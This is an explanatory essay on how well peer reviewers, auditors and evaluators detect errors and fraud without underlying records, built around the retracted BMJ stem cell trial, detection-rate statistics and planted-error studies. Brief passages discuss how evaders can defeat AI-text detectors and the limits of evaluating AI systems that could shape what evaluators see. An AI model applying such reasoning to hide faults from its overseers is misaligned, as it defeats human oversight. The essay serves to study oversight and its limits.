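# Whether expert reviewers detect errors and fraud without access to the underlying context

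## What reviewing without context means and how detection is measured

An expert reviewer examines work that someone else made and knows enough to judge it. Journals ask researchers to review manuscripts, companies pay auditors to examine their accounts, and AI developers use people or other models to check what their systems produce. Reviewers usually receive the finished work and have limited time to examine it. Much of the evidence that would settle whether the work is sound, such as raw data, ledgers, logs and abandoned analyses, stays with the people who made it. Researchers in medicine, accounting and computer science have used quite different methods to measure how many errors and frauds reviewers can catch without that evidence.

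Outside experts reviewed the manuscript of a clinical trial for The BMJ, a British medical journal, without reviewing the individual patient data, the file with one row per participant. The trial, published on 29 October 2025, tested stem cell infusions in 396 patients who had suffered a first heart attack, at three hospitals in Iran. The original press release, reproduced in BMJ Group's *Expression of concern placed on research paper* (2025), gave heart failure rates of 2.77 per 100 person-years with the infusion and 6.48 without it. *Sleuths flag ‘complete mismatch’ in data of BMJ stem cell study*, an article on the news site Retraction Watch, reconstructs the sequence from the journal's review reports. The journal raised concerns about data sharing in its first decision, the researchers replied that they had uploaded the data, and a reviewer noted that only editors could open the file.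 An open copy appeared after the last round of review. The BMJ later conceded, in a notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts cardiac stem cell paper, removes authors*, that the data "were not reviewed by the journal before publication".

Three days after publication, Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, opened the trial's data file. *An Open Letter to the BMJ Editorial Board* (Bishop, Avenell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial was supposed to enrol people below 65, but 127 of the 396 participants were 65 or older, and the oldest was 86. The next day, the psychologist Nick Brown reported that a set of blood test values repeated, almost without exception, every 101 rows. A reanalysis on the blog Science Surf, *Is there a data agnostic method to find repetitive data*, confirmed the pattern by counting identical blocks at every spacing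 from 50 to 150 rows; the count peaked at 101. The BMJ retracted the trial on 31 March 2026.

Neither Bishop nor Brown is a cardiologist, but both had the file and long practice in looking for bad data, so this case alone cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. That requires experiments, which need terms that distinguish access from skill.

### Product and context

The *product* is the finished thing under review, such as a manuscript, a financial statement, or an AI system's answer. *Context* is anything relevant to the product that is not in it. There are three kinds of context, and the BMJ trial includes an example of each.

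*Underlying records* are the case-specific material used to make the product. Here they are the 396 rows of patient data. For a company they would be invoices and ledgers, and for a computational study they would be code and logs.

The *history* of a product is the record of how it came to have its present form. According to Bishop and colleagues, researchers changed a stem cell trial's start date in a public registry after the study had finished, which made the trial appear to have been registered before recruitment began when it had been registered afterwards. The BMJ does not publish trials registered late. A reviewer could have read the manuscript carefully without learning of the change, because the evidence was in older versions of the registry entry. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* (2026) described the timing of registration as still under investigation.

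*Domain or situational knowledge* is what a reviewer must know about the field or the particular setting to make sense of the material under review. Retraction Watch's *BMJ places expression of concern on heavily criticized stem cell paper* (2025) reports that Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, a researcher at the University of Wollongong, found that nearly half the recorded heart rates were divisible by five. If final digits were evenly spread, about a fifth would be. But staff on a busy ward may well round a pulse to the nearest five, and only someone who knows how wards record heart rates can say how much rounding is too much. Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* sets out a checklist for people who compile medical evidence, which includes the question of whether a trial's recruitment is plausible. To answer it for this trial, a reviewer would need some idea of how many first heart attacks three hospitals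 in Shiraz treat in a year.

An editor can demand records from a researcher and look up the history of a registration, but domain knowledge has to come from the reviewer or from a second reviewer who has it. Someone with a shipping company's complete ledgers can still miss a fictitious voyage because they do not know how long the route takes.

### Error and fraud

Faults in a product can be accidental errors or deliberate fraud. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines fraud in its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". Similarly, the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of scientific misconduct, quoted in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism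 but not unintended error.

The distinction between error and fraud matters to detection because a fraudster shapes what the reviewer sees. Someone who transposes two digits by accident doesn't hide the mistake, and it may well conflict with a total elsewhere on the page, whereas someone who invents a sale can also invent the invoice and adjust the total. The IAASB accordingly warns auditors that they are more likely to miss a misstatement due to fraud than one due to error. The risk is higher still when managers rather than employees commit the fraud, since managers can often alter the accounting records or override controls. The IAASB adds that procedures that are effective at detecting error may not be effective at detecting fraud.

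Access to records helps only as far as the records are honest. After readers found the faults in the stem cell data, the trial's researchers sent the journal a replacement dataset. An editor who had received only that replacement before publication would have had records to review but would still have depended on the researchers to be honest.

Finding a fault is also different from establishing fraud. Brown told Retraction Watch that the discrepancies could not have arisen by chance, but the researchers maintained that they were unintentional and came from merging hospital datasets. The BMJ retracted the paper on grounds of reliability and asked the Iranian regulator to investigate the trial. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a comment on a study of spine surgery trials, argues that checks on a publication can reveal errors, impossible values or patterns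 inconsistent with randomisation, but only an investigation can determine why they are there. Most experiments on reviewers measure whether they detect faults, and few measure whether they can distinguish fraud from carelessness.

### Visible and hidden faults

A *visible fault* is one that someone with enough knowledge and care could establish from the product alone. A *hidden fault* leaves no reliable trace in the product, so a reviewer can establish it only from context. If reviewers miss a visible fault, more time, better training or a more capable reviewer might help. None of these helps with a hidden fault, because the product doesn't contain the information needed to establish it. This limit can also be stated mathematically.

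The repeating blood tests were hidden in this sense because a table of averages doesn't show the order of the rows, and a copied block of plausible values produces plausible averages.

The ages are a harder case. The supplement to *Prevention of Acute Myocardial Infarction Induced Heart Failure*, by Attar, Mirhosseini and colleagues, gives an age limit of 18 to 65 and, some pages later, a mean age of 58.7 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 10.8. Together, these figures gave readers reason to suspect that some patients were too old for the trial. The upper limit is only 6.3 years, or 0.58 standard deviations, above the mean, and on a bell-shaped curve about 28% of patients would be older than that. But ages need not follow a bell curve. If most patients were in their early sixties and a minority were much younger, everyone could be under the limit with the same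 mean and standard deviation. For ages between 18 and 65 with that mean, the standard deviation can be as large as 16. The product therefore justified asking for the data but did not prove an error. A reviewer who asked could have settled the question by sorting the age column. According to Bishop and colleagues, however, the reviewers commented only on the first version of the manuscript, so they may not have seen these exact figures.

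### Detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate

The number of frauds a reviewer catches means little by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty products that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound products that the reviewer flags. The *base rate* is the share of all products under review that are faulty, which doesn't depend on the reviewer.

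In an invented example, a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 contain false data, a base rate of 10%. The journal tries one check that uses only the summary tables in each manuscript and another that uses the underlying records.

| Invented example | Check on summary tables | Check on records |
|---|---|---|
| False submissions flagged, of 100 | 6 | 85 |
| Sound submissions flagged, of 900 | 18 | 45 |
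| Detection rate | 6% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 6 of 24 (25%) | 85 of 130 (about 65%) |
| False submissions among those passed | 94 of 976 (9.6%) | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |

The check on records raises more false alarms than the check on summary tables (45 against 18), but its flags are much more likely to be right because its ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate is higher (17 against 3). Before any check, the odds that a submission is false are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio, which gives 3 to 9 (25%) for the summary tables and 17 to 9 (about 65%) for the records. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

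The last row of the table shows that passing the check on summary tables lowers the chance that a submission is false only from 10% to 9.6%, so a pass gives an editor almost no reassurance.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions were false, a flag based on the summary tables would be right about 3% of the time and a flag based on the records about 15%. If 400 were false, the figures would be about 67% and 92%. A detection method that performs well on a batch of suspicious papers can therefore produce mostly false accusations when applied to ordinary ones.

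### How researchers measure detection

To calculate a detection rate, a researcher has to know which products are faulty. Four study designs establish this in different ways, each with its own weakness.

In a study with *seeded errors*, the researcher inserts faults into a product, sends it to reviewers and counts how many they find. The main advantage is that the researcher knows exactly how many faults were inserted. But the researcher also chooses the faults, which may be cruder or subtler than the errors people really make. In a manuscript, they are nearly always visible, because reviewers have to be able to find them, and nobody is trying to conceal them. A seeded-error study can therefore show how much reviewers overlook of what is on the page, but very little about how well they would detect a competent fraudster.

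A *controlled game with a planted fault* adds an opponent. The researcher gives one party a secret, such as a wrong answer to defend or a defect to conceal, and a judge or a team of auditors tries to uncover it under fixed rules about what they may see. The researcher can then vary the access and keep everything else the same. But the deceiver is playing a part, for low stakes and within rules that real fraudsters ignore. The investigators also generally know that there may be something to find, while an auditor in the tenth uneventful year with the same client is less likely to expect a problem.

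Researchers can also *compare reviewers with and without access*, giving one group the product alone and another the product with its records. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research and write it up, a language model looked for methodological faults in the papers alone and then in the papers with their code and logs. This design measures the value of context more directly than any other. But if researchers use the records to decide which products are faulty, reviewers who have those records are being graded against their own source, and their detection rate will look better than it should. The comparison also depends on obtaining the records. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes how the journal Anaesthesia emailed the researchers behind submitted trials over nine months to request patient data and code. If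 those with something to hide are slower to reply, a comparison limited to the trials that came with data will leave out many of the cases that matter most.

*Retrospective studies of exposed frauds* examine who caught each fraud, how long it took and what signs were present. No experiment can match the real concealment in these cases, or the real money or careers at stake. But the studies include only frauds that were discovered. A fraud that left traces in the published figures is more likely to be discovered than one that left none, so these studies make fraud look more detectable from the product than it is. Hindsight adds to this bias because a warning sign is easy to recognise once the outcome is known. A sample made up only of frauds also cannot show how often the same sign appears in honest work.

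The detection rate is the number of frauds caught divided by the total number of frauds. Outside an experiment, nobody can count the uncaught ones, so it is hard to know how much fraud there is. Suppose the invented journal ran only the check on summary tables and investigated every flag thoroughly. It would confirm 6 false submissions in 1,000 and might conclude that 0.6% of its submissions were false, when the true figure was 10%. With the check on records, its estimate would be 8.5%. Retraction Watch counts 14 articles retracted by The BMJ since 1989, which is consistent with either very little fraud or very little detection.

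Published estimates for clinical trials vary in this way. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, found false data in 14% of more than 500 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. The TRACT checklist paper cites a figure of 44% from the same work, based on trials whose patient-level data he examined. Those trials may not be typical of the rest, so 44% can't be taken as the true base rate any more than 14% can. Combining two independent checks can help a little, because if they keep finding the same frauds, there are probably few left of the kind they can find. But this reasoning doesn't cover faults that neither check could have caught.

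## Why missing information limits what any reviewer can detect

In the extreme case, no check could catch a fault. More often, sound and faulty work look slightly different to a reviewer, and the size of that difference limits how well anyone can tell them apart. Much of the theory behind this limit comes from statistics papers published between 1933 and 1953, which dealt with samples and hypotheses rather than journals or audits.

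### Review as a statistical test

The *view* is everything a reviewer receives, such as a manuscript, or a manuscript with its data file. Sound work produces a view *x* with probability *P*₀(*x*), and faulty work produces it with probability *P*₁(*x*). However reviewers reason, their policy amounts to flagging the views in some set *A* and passing the rest. Their false alarm rate is *P*₀(*A*) and their detection rate is *P*₁(*A*).

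In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) sought a rule for testing hypotheses that would not be wrong too often in the long run. They did not expect a test to reveal whether a particular hypothesis was true. They distinguished two kinds of error, which they compared to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

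Suppose, in another invented example, that a reviewer sees only the summary tables of 100 sound and 100 faulty manuscripts.

| How the summary tables look | Of 100 sound | Of 100 faulty | Ratio of faulty to sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Slightly odd | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Very odd | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Impossible | 0 | 5 | Infinite |

A reviewer who flags only the impossible tables catches 5% of the faulty manuscripts with no false alarms, a gap of 5 points. Flagging the very odd tables as well catches 20% of the faulty manuscripts but also flags 5% of the sound ones, a gap of 15. Adding the slightly odd tables raises those figures to 40% and 20%, a gap of 20, and flagging everything brings the gap back to zero. No policy can produce a gap larger than 20 points, because each flagged row adds its own difference to the gap, and the best policy flags every row with a positive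 difference and no others.

The same argument works for any view. The largest possible gap between detection rate and false alarm rate is the *total variation distance* between *P*₀ and *P*₁:

TV(*P*₀, *P*₁) = max over *A* of [*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*)] = ½ Σ |*P*₁(*x*) − *P*₀(*x*)|

The sum runs over all possible views. *A Course in Density Estimation* (Devroye, 1987) describes the distance as the area you would have to cut from one distribution and paste elsewhere to turn it into the other, if you drew both as shapes. The distance is 0 if sound and faulty work produce each view equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same view. Reviewers can't do better than this distance allows by making random decisions, since a random policy only averages the results of fixed ones.

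If half the products are faulty, a reviewer with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* has an accuracy of ½*d* + ½(1 − *f*), or (1 + *d* − *f*)/2. Since *d* − *f* can be at most TV, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% for the table above. If half the invented journal's submissions were faulty, the check on summary tables, which detects 6% of faulty submissions and falsely flags 2% of sound ones, would be right 52% of the time. The check on records, with rates of 85% and 5%, would be right 90% of the time.

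Those two figures are the limits only if each check uses all the information in its material. A measured gap of 4 points shows that the distance is at least 0.04, because someone else reading the same tables might do better.

Researchers who study the detection of AI-written text often express the ceiling in terms of the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of such detectors, gives the bound as

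AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

A distance of 0.04 allows an AUROC of at most 0.54, and a distance of 0.80 allows at most 0.98. Even the best detector for a given view may not reach these limits. In the invented table, for example, the formula allows 0.68, but ranking the rows by their ratios achieves 0.61. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) suggests that a plagiarism detector should have a detection rate above 90% and a false alarm rate below 1%, which requires a distance above 0.89.

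### Summaries and garbled views

Suppose a researcher turns a file of patient data into a table of averages. Any policy that works on the table is also available to someone with the file, who can compute the averages and apply the same policy. That person can match every result available from the table and may be able to do better. This is the reasoning behind the *data-processing inequality*. If *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are the distributions of the view after processing, then

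TV(*Q*₀, *Q*₁) ≤ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

The inequality still holds if the processing is random, such as deleting rows by lottery, because the person with the file could run the same lottery. Devroye points out that any reversible (one-to-one) transformation, such as a change of units, leaves the distance unchanged.

The limit holds only if the processing treats sound and faulty files alike. A fraudster who types a false table into the manuscript when the file is sound breaks that condition, and an editor with only the file would miss the fault. An editor with both the manuscript and the file can always ignore the file. Extra context therefore never lowers the limit for an ideal reasoner, though it sometimes misleads people.

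Rereading a manuscript, running statistical software on its tables, or taking a vote among five referees who have the same manuscript can improve a poor judgment, but only up to the accuracy that the information in the manuscript allows. Nothing a reviewer does with the manuscript can raise that limit unless someone adds a fact about the case that was not in it.

Two views with the same distance may not be equally useful. Suppose the journal's software combines the last two rows of the invented table into one category called "suspicious". The largest gap is still 20 points. But at a base rate of 10% there are nine sound manuscripts for every faulty one, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag only views whose ratio of faulty to sound manuscripts in the table is above 9. Before the change, only the impossible tables met that threshold. The combined category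 has 20 faulty manuscripts to 5 sound ones, a ratio of 4, so the reviewer should now pass everything, and the detection rate falls from 5% to zero.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a stricter comparison, which he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One view is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, people can use it to achieve any combination of expected losses they could achieve with the other. Blackwell related this to a second condition, that someone with the first view can use a random device to imitate the second without knowing whether the work is sound. The imitation must have the right distribution both when the work is sound and when it is faulty. The second view is then a *garbling* of the first. For example, a table of averages is a garbling of a data file, and producing it requires no randomness.

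Blackwell proved that a view is always at least as informative as any garbling of it, meaning a version with information removed or noise added. For a choice between two hypotheses, such as sound and faulty, he also proved the converse, that if one view is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Later proofs of the general equivalence assumed finitely many outcomes, a restriction Blackwell removed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). With two hypotheses, the more informative view allows a detection rate at least as high at every false alarm rate.

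The theorem therefore implies that if a manuscript is a garbling of the manuscript and its records together, an ideal reasoner with the manuscript alone will never outperform an ideal reasoner with both, whether the decision is to publish, to retract or to open an investigation. A brilliant reviewer who has only the manuscript can still outperform a careless one who also has the data files, but only because of that carelessness.

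### What good reasoning can still do

A capable reviewer can reach the limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best policy for a fixed false alarm rate is to rank the views by the ratio *P*₁(*x*)/*P*₀(*x*) and flag from the top down until the permitted false alarms run out. Any other policy with the same false alarm rate replaces some of these views with ones that have lower ratios, so it cannot catch more faulty work. With 5% false alarms allowed in the invented table, the best policy flags the impossible and very odd manuscripts and catches 20% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who flagged the impossible manuscripts and a third of the slightly odd ones would raise as many false alarms but catch about 12%.

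Neyman and Pearson also showed how an ordinary method can waste information. Suppose someone has five numbers from a bell-shaped population with a known mean and wants to test whether the population is more spread out than it should be, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best test measures how far the numbers lie from the known mean, while a common alternative measures how far they lie from their own average. If the true standard deviation is twice what it should be, the best test misses the problem 42% of the time and the alternative 49%. Both tests use the same five numbers, but the alternative ignores the known mean.

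Domain knowledge often works like that known mean. The limit assumes a reasoner who knows how sound work (*P*₀) and faulty work (*P*₁) tend to look in the field. A nurse who knows how ward staff round heart rates has a better idea of *P*₀ than a mathematician with the same column of figures. The mathematician could learn this and get closer to the limit without any new records. But the number of heart attacks the trial's three hospitals treat in a year is a fact about the case, so learning it enlarges the view and can raise the limit itself.

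Even a reviewer who reasons well needs some idea of what kind of fault to look for. Neyman and Pearson showed that no single test is best at detecting both a mean that is too high and one that is too low. An auditor who doesn't know whether managers have inflated profits or hidden them faces the same problem. If the auditor splits the permitted false alarms between the two possibilities, they will catch fewer cases of each than an auditor who knew which to look for.

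Contradictions are the easiest views to judge. If sound work could never produce a view, then *P*₀(*x*) is zero and flagging it causes no false alarms, at any base rate. Neyman and Pearson give an example in a footnote. If the question is whether a bag contains a black ball, drawing one out answers it. In the stem cell trial, a standard deviation of 17 for the patients' ages would have been impossible given the age limits and the mean, so a reviewer could have proved an error from the manuscript alone. The reported value of 10.8 was possible, so a reviewer could not have proved an error from it, even with unlimited time.

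Reasoning can also help a reviewer decide what to ask for next. Blackwell considered how to test whether two traits with known frequencies in a population are independent or associated to a known degree. Suppose an auditor knows that 2% of a company's invoices come from new suppliers and that one manager approved 30% of all invoices. If the two are unrelated, about 0.6% of all invoices are from new suppliers and approved by this manager. Suppose the figure would be 1.5% if the manager were steering money to new suppliers. The auditor can draw invoices from any of four groups.

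| Group the auditor draws from | What the auditor looks for | Chance if unrelated | Chance if steering | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New suppliers | This manager's approval | 30% | 75% | 45 |
| This manager's approvals | New supplier | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| Other managers' approvals | New supplier | 2% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Established suppliers | This manager's approval | 30% | 29.1% | 0.9 |

At even odds, an investigator can reach 72.5% accuracy from a single invoice from a new supplier, and 51.5% from one of the invoices the manager approved. Blackwell proved that always drawing from the rarest group is more informative than any other mixture of the same number of draws. He added, without giving the proof, that this holds even if the investigator chooses each draw after seeing the last result.

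Which of the second and third groups is more useful depends on whether the auditor is more worried about a false accusation or a missed fraud. A new supplier among this manager's approvals multiplies the odds of steering by 2.5, so the second group can provide fairly strong evidence against the manager. A new supplier among other managers' approvals multiplies those odds by about 0.36, so the third group can provide fairly strong evidence in the manager's favour.

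### Forgers who know what the reviewer sees

People who make honest mistakes don't choose how their work will look to a reviewer, so it is reasonable to treat *P*₁ as fixed for them, but a forger can change it. In the invented table, forgers who check their arithmetic will never submit impossible figures, and those who borrow plausible averages from published trials can produce ordinary-looking tables as often as honest researchers do. They can do this without forging convincing patient data if nobody is going to ask for it. If forgers match honest researchers' frequencies in all four rows, the distance is zero and every policy has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate.

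*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* applies this argument to AI-written text. Someone who wants to evade a detector can use a more advanced language model to imitate human writing, reducing the distance between the two distributions. In its experiments, the estimated distance fell as the models became more advanced. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that a detector can use several samples from the same source. If the samples are independent and the distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Both arguments are right under their own assumptions, and which one applies depends on how closely the forger has matched *P*₀ and whether each new sample adds information.

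Suppose that 20% of genuine heart rates and 30% of invented ones are divisible by five. With one heart rate, the distance between genuine and invented data is 0.10, and a reviewer can be right at most 55% of the time if the two are equally likely. With 100 independent heart rates, the distance rises to roughly 0.75. Flagging every file with 25 or more heart rates divisible by five then catches about 89% of invented files and wrongly flags about 13% of genuine ones. If the journal asked for 400 heart rates, forgers would have to cut the share divisible by five from 30% to about 25% to be as hard to detect as they were with 100.

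LeCam (1973), in *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions*, gives the general rule that if a good but imperfect test based on *n* independent observations can separate two distributions, the Hellinger distance between them is of the order of 1/√*n*. Hellinger distance is related to total variation but is easier to calculate for repeated observations. To stay hidden as the number of records grows, a forger has to reduce the difference between forged and genuine records at that rate, so four times as many records require a match about twice as close.

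More rows of the same kind don't help a reviewer detect fabricated data that exactly match the expected distribution. If forgers know that the journal will count final digits, they can choose the digits at random in the right proportions, and that test won't expose them with 100 rows or 100,000. The calculation also holds only if the rows are independent. The repeating blood values in the stem cell trial, however they came about, were plausible one row at a time. The pattern was visible only across rows, so a reviewer who examined each patient separately could have checked all 396 without noticing it.

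A different kind of record can help a reviewer more than a longer version of the same one. Someone who invents a sale might need to forge only an invoice if that is all the auditor sees. If the auditor also sees the delivery log and a statement sent directly by the customer's bank, the forger has to make the dates and amounts agree across all three, and may not be able to alter the bank's statement. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) recommends the same two remedies for evaluating AI systems: let the evaluator distinguish cases that previously looked identical, or add a source of information that the evaluated system does not control.

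Forgers' goals also limit how closely their work can resemble honest work. Someone who invents a trial usually wants a striking result, and someone who falsifies accounts usually wants higher profits. If honest work rarely produces such results, *P*₁ and *P*₀ will differ somewhat. But the difference may be small, and an editor who treated every striking result as suspect would reject the most important honest work along with the frauds.

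### Where the argument stops

This limit applies when what the reviewer sees is fixed. A reviewer who can ask for the data may have more to go on than one who must decide from the manuscript alone, even before any data arrive, because long delays and refusals may be more common when work is faulty. In principle, the same formulas apply if the whole exchange is counted as what the reviewer sees, but the distributions then depend on what the reviewer asks and how forgers expect the reviewer to ask it.

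The argument also assumes an ideal reasoner who knows both distributions and has unlimited time to calculate. Real evaluators may be unable to find a difference that exists in principle, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives a separate limit for AI evaluators with limited computing power. Nobody knows *P*₁ for scientific fraud, because undetected frauds are missing from every sample. The distance between the two distributions is therefore unknown for a real journal's manuscripts, so the theory can't give the highest detection rate its reviewers could achieve.

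A detection rate alone cannot show how far reviewers fall below the limit set by missing information. If reviewers catch 6% of false submissions, the other 94% may contain almost no evidence that they are false, or reviewers may have missed evidence that was on the page. A seeded-error study can distinguish between these explanations if every planted error is visible in the manuscript.

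## How many planted errors peer reviewers find in a manuscript

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at The BMJ took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The researchers were testing whether it helps to hide the authors' names from reviewers or to make reviewers sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

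In the same year, Baxt and colleagues tested the reviewers of another journal, Annals of Emergency Medicine, with a fictitious manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. According to KevinMD (2013), a blog for physicians, the manuscript went to 203 reviewers. They missed about two thirds of the major errors.

The largest of these experiments was also a trial of reviewer training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent BMJ reviewers three manuscripts, several months apart. Each was a published report of a randomised trial with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Of the 607 reviewers who entered the training trial, between 418 and 522 reviewed each manuscript, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers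 detect*, analysed which errors the reviewers found.

| Experiment | Planted errors | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major | About 3 | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

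Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. On Schroter's first paper, the mean was 2.58 errors and the standard deviation was 1.9. Callaham, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. Schroter's figures may slightly overstate reviewers' performance, because only 48% of the reviewers approached agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

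### Visible errors that reviewers missed

Most of the planted errors were visible in the manuscript itself. For example, a reviewer could tell that a trial's randomisation was biased from the description of the procedure, without seeing patient files. Schroter and colleagues also chose trials about medical records and communication, which apply to every area of health care, so that reviewers wouldn't miss errors for lack of specialist knowledge. The reviewers had what they needed to find most of the errors, so the misses mainly reflect how much time and attention they gave the papers and what they thought the task was.

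Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect major errors "concerned with the context of study". Such errors may be harder to detect from the manuscript alone. For example, a reviewer has to know what earlier trials found to judge whether a new one was worth doing, and the manuscript may cite those trials selectively. Gaps in reviewers' domain knowledge therefore probably account for some of the misses.

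A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, scored how well The BMJ's review process had dealt with problems in 12 articles. The median score was 4.5 for errors in the research itself and 2 for errors in the "mental model", the background beliefs on which the research rested. This result fits Schroter's warning, but 12 articles are too few to support much.

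Reviewers' expectations also affect what they notice. Emerson and colleagues prepared two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether they reported a positive finding or no difference between treatments. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that the 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedic journals, found more errors in the no-difference version. They also gave the same methods higher marks in the positive version.

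Something similar may have happened in Schroter's trial. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that the manuscripts came from published articles. A few assumed that the papers were therefore good, while others guessed that someone had added errors, so they looked harder.

### What training changed

Schroter's trial compared a full day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package and no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the face-to-face group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Trained reviewers thus found about one more error than untrained ones, but even the self-taught group missed almost two thirds. Trained reviewers spent no longer on the paper than untrained ones.

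By the third paper, about six months after training, the gap had narrowed. The trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors on average and the control group found 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The control group had improved without training, perhaps because the third paper's errors were easier to find or because its members had learned what sort of paper to expect.

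The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed 10 studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to check papers against a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods.

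Longer training might help more, but the evidence conflicts. Schroter and colleagues (2004) cite observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. KevinMD describes a later study of 2,856 reviews for Annals of Emergency Medicine, in which neither such training nor academic rank significantly predicted review quality.

### Whether reviewers stop once they have enough

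Reviewers may see more errors than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, made this point in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had reviewed the BMJ paper with eight inserted errors, not knowing it was part of an experiment. She told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did much the same. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their trial too.

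Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to publish. Most of Schroter's reviewers correctly recommended rejection. In the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they reported only 24% of its major errors on average. If the aim is to detect faulty manuscripts, 76% is the relevant detection rate. But these reviewers received no sound manuscript for comparison, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

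Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Schroter and colleagues (2008) report that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified the biased randomisation. Among those who did not reject, the figure was below 40% for every paper. This suggests that early stopping, where reviewers stop listing errors once they have enough to reject a paper, does not explain the low counts. If it did, reviewers who did not reject should have listed more errors, because someone who asks for revisions has to say what needs revising.

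The comparison isn't entirely fair, because finding errors leads reviewers to reject a paper. The two groups would differ even if every reviewer had read the whole manuscript, and the figures don't show how many more errors the rejecting reviewers would have listed if asked. Greenhalgh's objection therefore still applies to the rejecting reviewers, who were the majority. It doesn't explain why most of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection failed to mention that the randomisation was biased.

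### Readers looking for contradictions

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published article for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot all be true. The participants did not have to give a verdict on the article, which reported a study of stem cell treatment in 391 patients with heart failure. It contained 39 discrepancies by the final count, none of them planted.

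Some of the errors could be found with arithmetic alone. The control group had 200 patients, so any percentage of the group had to be a multiple of 0.5, but a table gave 18.1%. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1546 to 1539, a change of −7, but the article gave the change as −29.3.

Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. They most often noticed that the two groups had started with significantly different ejection fractions (the share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat), but 82% missed this too. None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure symptom scale that runs from 1 to 4.

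Half the participants were medical students, so the average slightly understates what experienced reviewers could do. Among those who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task, the detection rate was 11.5%. The scoring was also generous, because a reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type.

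Participants missed errors partly because many did not do what the researchers had asked. When Cole and colleagues later asked how they had read the paper, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or thinking about the conclusions, as doctors normally do when they read a trial. Those who spent longer found more errors, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

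The same article also had a hidden fault. Its data were identical to those in another publication that described a randomised trial of 578 patients.

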